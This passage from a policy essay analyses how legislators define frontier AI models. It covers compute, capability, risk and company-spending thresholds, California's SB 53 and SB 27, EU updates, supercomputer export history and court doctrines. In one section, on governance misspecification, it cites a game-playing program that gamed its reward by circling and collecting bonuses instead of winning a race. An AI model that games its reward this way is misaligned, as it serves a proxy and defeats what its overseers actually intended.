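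The most serious objection is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about the dangers of advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also warns, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to "widespread null compliance".

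The Future of Life Institute's bill partly reverses this incentive. A court deciding whether a model is defective would consider how thoroughly the developer had tested it. If the developer could not produce the required records, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. Ignorance would then be a poor defence, but only after somebody had been hurt and had sued.

Legislators who want to act earlier can base the duty to test on something other than test results. An earlier version of California's SB 53 did this. According to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments required large developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded them. Compute and revenue determined who counted as a large developer, so a company could not avoid the law by declining to test. This seems the best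 use of capability thresholds, though legislators would still need compute or some other criterion to decide who must test.

### Using risk to set the level

A dangerous capability does not always mean a high risk, because the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can stop them. Regulators in some other industries set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that set two limits require operators to reduce any risk between them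 as far as reasonably practicable.

Koessler and her co-authors suggest using risk limits to decide where capability thresholds should go. A regulator or company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose the limit is an expected 1 in 10,000 additional biological attacks a year. A simple model of the risk would be:

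added attacks per year = groups that try × added chance of success × share of requests that safeguards miss

If ten groups try each year, the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and its safeguards miss 5% of requests, the answer is 10 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit. To release the model, the developer could reduce the safeguards' miss rate to 1% or weaken the model's knowledge of biology.

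However, nobody knows how many groups would try. The original model would be within the limit if one group tried instead of ten, but would exceed it fiftyfold if a hundred did. The paper therefore advises against deciding on the basis of risk estimates alone. It also warns that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and that somebody has to decide how much benefit would justify a given risk of death.

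Estimating risk is still worthwhile. Companies have tended to set capability thresholds by asking whether an ability *could* cause a catastrophe, and ignoring the likelihood can make the thresholds too strict. Applying the same risk limit to different dangers can also show that a company is treating one more leniently than another. But these uses inform decisions by companies and regulators. Developers need a legal trigger that lets them determine whether the law covers them, and they cannot determine this from an estimate that varies a hundredfold with one unknown number.

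### Covering only what regulators do not understand

The Institute for Law & AI has suggested a category modelled on "new chemical substances", which would cover models that are not yet well understood. This comes closest to the original argument for frontier rules, that nobody can fully predict what the most advanced models will do. Old models would also leave the category without anyone having to revise a numerical threshold.

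Determining whether a regulator understands a model is much harder than checking whether a chemical is on a list. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the law would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or an agency with power to sort models by a set procedure. The proxy could well be compute again. An agency would need a way to ignore the many new models that are unfamiliar only because nobody has examined them.

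A chemical such as benzene is also the same substance whoever makes it, but a developer can change a familiar model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide how much change makes a model new. One possible approach is a framework in the Joint Research Centre's collection that treats modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour, but someone would have to test that behaviour first.

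A definition based on novelty would stop covering a model once its dangers were well understood, even if it could help a novice make nerve gas. Novelty is therefore a suitable trigger for duties to test and report, but a legislature would need other rules for dangers that regulators had already confirmed.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models instead of trying to classify the models. They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates drugs mainly as individual products, partly because a drugmaker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Banks provide continuing services, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The law often regulates firms when the danger depends on how they operate from day to day.

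Some of the risks they describe do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, which a foreign government could steal and use to train its own models. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things. Two models could also be more dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model trained on secret data about pathogens. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming.

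Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget before it begins training, so it would know in advance whether the law applied. The law would cover few companies, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They also expect the leading firms and their spending to change more slowly than the models.

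The $1 billion figure is precise, but the definition of the spending that counts towards it is less so. It covers work to develop models on large and diverse datasets with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. A company would have to decide whether that included a speech-recognition team, or a cluster that trained models at night and served customers by day. Auditors already settle similar accounting questions, but a company spending close to $1 billion would have some freedom to settle these in its own favour.

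Regulating the company also makes some duties easier to write. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, lawyers must decide whether a small update counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find in their systems. Companies would also make extra disclosures before decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether they described those decisions as releasing a new model or improving an old one.

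### Company tests in SB 53 and SB 27

California already uses a company test, the revenue threshold in SB 53. The Assembly committee first set it at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Research spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is doing the work that makes the duties necessary. The well-funded start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test in any year it spent more than $1 billion on research, even if it had no revenue.

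On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which has a test much like theirs. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, by White, reports that Becker presented the bill with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It applies to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, this means a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, supports the bill because it could slow AI development, and has advised one of the bill's sponsors.

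The bill's main duties would be difficult to impose through a trigger based only on models. From April 2027, a covered company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill leaves both numbers blank for now. The percentage depends on how the whole company uses its computing power, so testing a model could not reveal it. Companies would also publish reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute, and employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

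Lifland and colleagues found several ways around the bill, most of which come from its remaining compute threshold. Both restrictions cover only models above 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Because algorithms are improving, a new small model might well beat the older, larger model the company would otherwise have to use during the waiting period. The spending test also counts only research on models above the threshold, so a company that spent $900 million on large models and $600 million on small ones would not be covered at all, despite spending $1.5 billion in total.

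Checks on developers would also be weak at first, because developers could choose how to measure their computing power and independent verification of their reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. SB 27 may change substantially before the legislature votes on it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* adds that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the state's proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

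Even supporters of company rules are keeping model thresholds. A companion bill, AB 1, would revise SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz endorses both bills and expects critics to say that they favour the leading laboratories, but replies that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since the main restrictions apply only to frontier developers. That is a fair answer for SB 27, because its $1 billion test exempts small rivals.

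### Where a company test goes wrong

The three hypothetical models from earlier show how these triggers differ. Wren is a small distilled model with leading ability at cyberattacks, Heron is an ordinary model from a firm with $200 million in revenue, and Albatross is a leading model from a start-up with little revenue.

| Trigger | Wren | Heron | Albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability close to the best | Yes | No | Yes |
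| Dangerous abilities | Yes | No | Yes, if tests find them |
| Unfamiliar to regulators | Until they understand it | Until they understand it | Until they understand it |
| $1 billion in research spending | Only if its developer spends that much | Almost certainly not | Only if the start-up spends that much |
| SB 27 | Exempt from the research limits, whoever made it | Almost certainly not | Only if the start-up spends that much |

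Wren is the main problem for a company test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek in warning that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, which thresholds based on the developer may miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, but they think it would still be needed for the newest risks. They also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. This weakness already matters if the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leaders, as Epoch AI found in May 2026.

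Open-weight releases also weaken the comparison with banks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, fix faults and withdraw the service, much as a bank can change its procedures. Once the company publishes the weights, it has little control over what anyone does with them. The model is then like a drug that has left the factory, except that users can alter it. A company rule can require careful testing before publication, which may be the most useful time to intervene, but it doesn't cover companies below the threshold or outsiders who remove the safeguards.

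Splitting a company to avoid the law is an easier problem. If a group divided $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries, each would fall below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests in banking law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Independent partners are harder to deal with. Lifland and colleagues worry that under SB 27, start-ups could do research with a covered company's models without a waiting period, and that the results might get back to the company.

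It is mostly cruder measures that wrongly cover rich firms doing harmless work. A test based on total revenue or staff numbers would cover a supermarket chain experimenting with chatbots, and could miss Anthropic or OpenAI, which the California report describes as relatively small by headcount. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so a carmaker could probably spend $2 billion on driving software without being covered. The definition would still cover a phone company that spent $1.2 billion on a mediocre general assistant. That would be a tolerable mistake for reporting duties, which the company could easily afford. A cap on research would be harder to justify, because it would slow a company nowhere near the frontier.

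### Choosing and combining thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four groups, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of development, the model or its impact on the world. American law has examples of most of them. One developer threshold partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping records of workplace injuries. The limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which laboratories can test for, works like a threshold based on a model's capabilities.

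The report advises legislators, by default, to choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. If they want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If they fear misuse, they should look at test results for the relevant abilities, and if they fear disruption because many people depend on a system, they should look at how widely it is used. This helps explain the revenue test in SB 53. The report accepts ordinary company measures for exempting small developers but advises against relying on them to identify risky ones.

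Practical difficulties may then force a compromise. The report considers when a quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but they may have no way to discover the size of its training dataset. Impact is hard to measure for open models because their developers often don't know who uses them. The report suggests that websites hosting these models could publish download or usage figures. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a similar "reach" trigger for the EU, under which providers above certain thresholds would report how widely their models are used. This would complement evidence about capability and compute.

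The report concludes that no single threshold is adequate. It would use compute only as an initial filter, if at all, and it describes risk evaluations and observed impact as promising but not yet fully practical. How legislators combine the measures also matters, as the change from "or" to "and" in SB 1047 showed. They can avoid some of that trade-off by attaching different duties to each measure. Compute or research spending could determine who must run tests, and the results could determine which models need stronger safeguards. Wren would still be exempt if its developer were small, unless a regulator could also designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

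*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. The 2025 report advised against treating any such choice as permanent. It recommended that policymakers be able to change the metrics as well as the threshold values, since a regulator allowed only to raise or lower a compute threshold cannot replace it with a capability test.

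## Updating a definition and defending it in court

Whichever measure legislators choose, they will have to revise it as AI changes. A revision can come too late to be useful, and in the United States a court may strike it down. American officials faced such delays when they used a threshold of computing power to control supercomputer exports.

### Supercomputers and MTOPS

From August 1991 to April 2006, the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It required a licence to export machines above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, where buyers might use them to design weapons, but it did not want American manufacturers to lose ordinary sales. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and later GAO reports show how far the threshold moved.

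| Date | Level above which these exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new formula |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002. Presidents could raise it with immediate effect, and they mostly did so to keep up with the computers on the market. In August 2000, for example, the government expected computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000.

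This made sense if the aim was to control only machines that foreign buyers couldn't easily get, but a computer is just as useful for designing weapons after it becomes common. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. A 1998 law required the president to address all such uses when he changed the threshold, but GAO found only 22 in his report.

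MTOPS was also failing as a measure of performance. The rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the computer retrieved data from memory and how its parts were connected. The controls also applied to individual machines, while engineers were learning to link many cheap ones into clusters. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. Running these clusters was harder than building them, but GAO reported that the necessary expertise existed worldwide. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" as a basis for licensing.

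In December 2000, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to find a better measure. The department replied that it was already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of this. Meanwhile, the government kept using the old unit, and GAO reported in 2002 that the limit had more than doubled that January. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the department convened the panel in 2004, and the president adopted a new formula in February 2006.

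The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the replacement. The formula takes the number of high-precision operations a computer can perform each second and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which were designed for scientific calculation, or 0.3 for all others. This corrected a bias in the MTOPS formula, which had overrated machines built from ordinary processors. It didn't solve the problem of clusters, as two of the guide's examples show. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors, each capable of 0.0052 trillion operations a second, scores:

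0.3 × 1,024 × 0.0052 ≈ 1.6 weighted teraflops

That is twice the limit of 0.75. Suppose a buyer puts 1,024 equally fast processors into 256 small servers and connects them by Ethernet, an ordinary office network. The formula then counts only one server, with four processors:

0.3 × 4 × 0.0052 ≈ 0.006 weighted teraflops

The cluster scores less than 1% of the limit no matter how many servers the buyer adds. The Cray's faster connections make it better at many tasks, but probably not 256 times better.

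GAO couldn't determine why the government had chosen 0.75 over other figures, because officials hadn't documented their reasoning. Since 2002, exporters had been allowed to sell 29 computers only under extensive conditions, and 28 of those would no longer need a licence. Commerce and Defense officials replied that they had compared data from industry, academia and intelligence sources, and that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyse every military use.

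### Governance misspecification

Some legal researchers call this kind of failure "governance misspecification". The idea comes from AI research, where engineers who reward a system for something measurable may not get what they wanted. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its goal was to score points, and it scored more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and collecting bonuses than by winning the race. Similarly, every company can obey a rule written around a proxy while the danger the rule was meant to prevent grows.

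Better computing clusters weakened the export controls even when nobody was trying to evade them. A developer may also deliberately distill a model to stay below a compute threshold. In both cases, officials usually have to apply the rule as written, even when that defeats its purpose.

One reply is that every rule sometimes gives the wrong result, and that a rule can be useful before it becomes outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the export controls, wrote that the MTOPS formula had worked well for more than a decade. GAO, which had less reason to defend the formula, had found it invalid after nine years. But even on GAO's account, it may have served its purpose for several years.

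The history of MTOPS suggests that governments find it much easier to change a threshold's value than its metric. Compute thresholds may need both changes, because no compute value can separate a harmless small model from a dangerous one of the same size.

### Updating the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which can amend non-essential parts of a law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The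 Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way.

So far the Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and having a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

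LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although the Commission relies on criteria like these to designate dangerous models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold.

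On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. As of December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold. If it has not, it can now punish companies based on a threshold that a 2025 study for its own Joint Research Centre recommended raising tenfold.

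The delay therefore has little to do with legal procedure. Some governments want the rules to cover fewer companies, but better algorithms may have made models trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous than they were in 2023. The Commission would have to choose between these concerns even if the procedure were faster.

### Updating SB 53

California has a slower process for updating its definitions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to change the definitions.

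Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. SB 1047 would also have let the state's Government Operations Agency replace the 10^26 figure from 2027, but the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million cost floor.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to adopt any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes, and to take into account the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. The department should also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers work out whether the law covers them before they train or deploy a model.

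These criteria favour measures such as compute and research spending. A capability test is neither simple nor available before training, so the department would have to give up two of its stated aims to recommend one. The department may well propose a different threshold, even if the main problem is what the threshold measures.

The legislature doesn't have to wait for this advice. AB 1, the bill that would lower the threshold to 10^25, is already before it. If California changes its definition, New York and Illinois will keep the old wording until they amend their own laws, and companies will lose the convenience of a single definition in all three states.

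### Updating a federal rule

If Congress passed a frontier-model law, it could let a federal agency update the definition. The agency would normally use notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed change, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule. The rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

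*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) estimates that the whole process takes from six months to more than four years. It takes an average of about 18 months at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration, though minor changes might be quicker. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall about fivefold in 18 months and 47-fold in three and a half years. A threshold that was right when the agency proposed it could therefore be badly out of date before anyone had to obey it.

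Agencies can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", such as an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. For decades, another agency used the exception to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator might make a similar argument about new models, but it would be safer for Congress to authorise a faster procedure in the law. For example, it could let the agency put a new definition into effect at once and take comments afterwards.

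### Small electric motors after *Loper Bright*

The dispute over small electric motors shows how a court might treat an agency's definition of a frontier model. The court upheld the Department of Energy's 3-horsepower limit because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Under the *Chevron* deference doctrine, that was enough, and the court didn't have to decide which side had the better definition.

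The Supreme Court abolished this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. An agency can still define a term if Congress has clearly told it to. The energy statute told the department to set tests and efficiency standards for small motors, but did not expressly tell it to define them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the department could still argue that Congress had implicitly given it this power, but would be less likely to win. If it lost that argument, the court would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute.

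Suppose Congress had enacted the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. To make the test easier to apply, an agency announces that in 2026 the law covers any model trained with more than 1.1×10^25 operations, assuming that the compute needed for the same performance has fallen threefold a year. A company whose model was trained with 2×10^25 operations sues, arguing that the compute needed has fallen only 1.6-fold a year, the lowest published estimate, which would put the threshold at 3.9×10^25.

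The court would first ask whether Congress gave the agency power to turn a performance test into a number. If the statute didn't say so, the agency might lose before the court considered algorithmic efficiency. If the agency had the power, the dispute over efficiency would be largely factual, and courts still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*. The agency would have a reasonable chance of winning, provided it had explained its choice better than officials explained the figure of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

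### Major questions and nondelegation

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a licensing law that lets an agency define frontier models by "technical conditions". The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to capability tests after a new method makes powerful models cheap to train. A sceptical court might decide that Congress never clearly authorised the change.

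This doctrine therefore threatens a new metric more than a new number, and officials already find a new metric harder to produce. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in the law that the agency may replace compute with another measure.

A statute that gives an agency too much freedom may violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its power to make laws. The doctrine is a weak limit at present, because Congress only has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The Court declined to adopt one in 2025, when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services.

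These three doctrines concern federal agencies and acts of Congress. They would matter for a federal frontier law, but a company challenging SB 53 would need other arguments.

### Vagueness

A state law can be challenged on the ground that its definition is too vague to satisfy due process. Courts worry that people won't have fair warning of what a vague law covers, and that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. They are strictest about criminal laws and laws that restrict speech, and more lenient about business regulation with civil penalties, partly because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. A company that a law clearly covers generally can't complain that the law would be unclear for somebody else.

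A vagueness challenge to the definition in SB 53 would probably fail, since most developers can tell whether they are above the threshold. A developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations has a better case, because the law doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data or restart training runs. Even then, a court could resolve the doubt in the developer's favour without striking down the definition.

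Definitions based on capabilities are more open to legal challenge, because a company fined under wording like the main definition in Executive Order 14110 could reasonably say it had to guess whether its model was covered. Relative thresholds that depend on a rival's undisclosed compute have the same weakness. An agency could solve both problems by publishing the tests or the compute figure in advance, and applying any change only to training that starts later.

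### Writing a definition that can change

An agency's definition is safest in court when the statute explicitly gives the agency power to define the term. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite American pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "declares to be a pest". A frontier-model law could work the same way, with some guidance added to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Congress might name the dangers it cares about, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and list the measures the agency may use. SB 53's instructions to the Department of Technology would be a good start for this guidance, although the department can only advise.

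The statute would set a broad purpose, and the agency would write the detailed test, much as Executive Order 14110 intended. Developers could rely on the test if the statute barred penalties against those whose models fell outside the test. The agency could still add a dangerous model to the category, but the change would not apply retroactively.

Congress can also tie a definition to a standard that somebody else maintains. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, including its future editions. The same approach could keep a frontier-model definition current with little effort from officials. But whoever wrote the standard would decide which companies the law covered, and those companies would have a strong incentive to influence the standard.

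A sunset clause forces legislators to revisit a definition by making the law expire on a set date unless they renew it. But if they can't agree, the duties disappear along with the outdated number. SB 1047 handled this better, because the original threshold would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. Legislators could also let the number expire but keep the duties, and require an agency to supply a new number.

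Requiring a review doesn't guarantee that it will be careful. The 1998 law on computer exports required the president to give Congress a justification for every change, and GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. Delegation also moves the lobbying from the legislature to the agency. The power to lower a threshold when small models become dangerous also lets the agency raise it when companies complain. If the law requires the agency to publish its evidence and reasons, outsiders can at least tell why the threshold changed, and a court has a record to review.

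### Litigation so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a state law's definition of a frontier model, and no challenge to one seems to be under way. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027. California's has been in force for almost a year, but few companies have much reason to attack its definition. The largest developers are clearly covered, and Anthropic supported the bill. The duties are fairly light, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that wanted to overturn the law might do better to argue that the compulsory reports violate freedom of speech, which has little to do with how the law defines a model.

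SB 53 also gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it, because the statute itself sets the threshold. The electric-motor manufacturers could argue that an agency had exceeded its powers, but that argument doesn't apply to a number the legislature chose. By removing the attorney general's power to change the definition, legislators made the law slower to update but probably easier to defend.

A pending lawsuit could require a court to define advanced AI without the help of a statute. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, as one of the plaintiffs announced in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. They are asking a California judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying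 "more capable" systems and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

If the groups won, the judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. The order would need a baseline, perhaps each company's best model on a certain date, and a way to tell whether a new model exceeds it. A model might be better at mathematics and worse at biology, or become more capable only when a customer gives it better tools. The court could hold the companies in contempt for disobeying the order, so the order would need to be at least as precise as a statute, and the judge would have much less time than a legislature to consult engineers.

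## How outcome-based regulation works

Legislators can avoid defining "frontier" or "more capable" by writing rules about harm. A city worried about delivery robots on its pavements, for example, could fine any operator whose robots injure more than a set number of people. The city would not need to know how much compute went into the robots' software, or whether that software was a model or a system.

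### Uses and outcomes

An outcome-based rule specifies the result people must achieve or avoid, while a use-based rule applies to people because of how they use a technology. Critics of frontier-model laws often call for regulating "uses" or "outcomes" without distinguishing them. The Texas bill that would have made employers write impact assessments for hiring software was use-based. An outcome-based rule would instead forbid employers to reject qualified applicants from one group far more often than those from another, however they made their hiring decisions.

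A law can apply to particular uses of AI, set rules about outcomes, or do both. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly depend on use, but many of the duties are procedures, such as keeping logs and monitoring a product after sale. A statute could also use training compute as its trigger and make developers pay for any damage their models cause. Dropping compute thresholds therefore doesn't automatically make a law outcome-based.

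Regulators in other industries have long used outcome rules, under the name "performance-based regulation". *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which summarises a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, calls an outcome rule a "performance standard" and contrasts it with a "design standard", which prescribes the means. Many rules fall somewhere in between. A regulator could tell a railway to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the second rule with a tape measure, but three feet is only a proxy for safety. Outcome rules often rely on proxies too, though usually ones much closer to the harm than training compute is.

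### The case against targeting a technology

Legal scholars warned against rules about particular technologies well before the frontier laws. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses pointed out that existing law covers what people do with new devices. For example, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new machine. She returned to the subject in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013). In her view, the reasons for regulating, such as safety, are seldom peculiar to one technology, so lawmakers should identify the newly possible activities that existing law handles badly and adjust the law to address them.

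Casey and Lemley (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *You Might Be a Robot*. They doubt that a right legal definition of robots or AI exists, so they advise legislators to "regulate verbs, not nouns" where they can. They warn that California's law on social media bots defines "bot" so broadly that it might cover a person with a smartphone. A more recent American bill, the GUARD Act of 2026, defines robots too narrowly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the bill covers certain robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so a six-legged robot with the same cameras would not be covered.

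Rules about conduct, such as driving, can also contain assumptions about technology. Casey and Lemley note that federal vehicle safety standards presume a human driver. According to an Insurance Journal (2019) article on their work, some American laws define the driver by where a person sits, so a passenger in the front of a self-driving car might be liable for a crash. Where a definition is unavoidable, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, or have regulators write definitions they expect to replace soon.

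*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". It warns that forecasts of technology are unreliable, and that early legislation invites biased enforcement and capture by the companies it regulates. These are reasons to rely on general law, but they also count against many outcome-based rules. For example, someone has to decide how many injuries delivery robots may cause, and the operators will lobby over the limit.

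In the EU, the same concern appears as the principle of technological neutrality. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) distinguishes three versions: law should treat technologies that do the same job alike, it should survive technical change, and it should not steer innovation towards a favoured method. All three lead to much the same advice, including that legislators should define things by function and specify results. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, produced the paper with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

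Meyers and colleagues argue that compute thresholds depart from this principle. The European Commission originally built the AI Act around AI systems and their uses, and lawmakers added the thresholds after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. Meyers and colleagues still accept a technical criterion if it is a reasonable proxy for risk, and companies had asked for one they could measure. The objection to compute therefore rests more on evidence that it is becoming a worse proxy than on the principle itself.

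### From a harm to an enforceable limit

Regulators have to make several decisions to write an outcome rule, and the delivery robot example shows where each can go wrong. Coglianese advises regulators of new technology to start with the problem and the chain of causes behind it. In this case the problem is injured pedestrians, so the city has to decide whether a bruise counts as an injury, and whether a robot has done harm if it forces a wheelchair user into the road when no car is coming.

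The city then needs a measure, such as injuries requiring hospital treatment per million deliveries. Counting by delivery favours operators with short routes, while counting by mile favours those whose robots travel long distances along empty pavements. The city also needs a limit, which can be based on a judgement about acceptable risk or on what existing technology can achieve. It might use the injury rate of human couriers on bicycles, for instance, or that of the best robot operator. In this example, the city chooses one injury per million deliveries.

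Three companies might be responsible for an injury: the robot's manufacturer, its operator and the developer of the model that steers it. Meyers and colleagues accept that making one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale avoids duplicated work. Once the product is on sale, they want every company in the supply chain to share what it knows about faults. The city could make the operator pay, because the operator chooses the routes and can demand compensation from its suppliers by contract.

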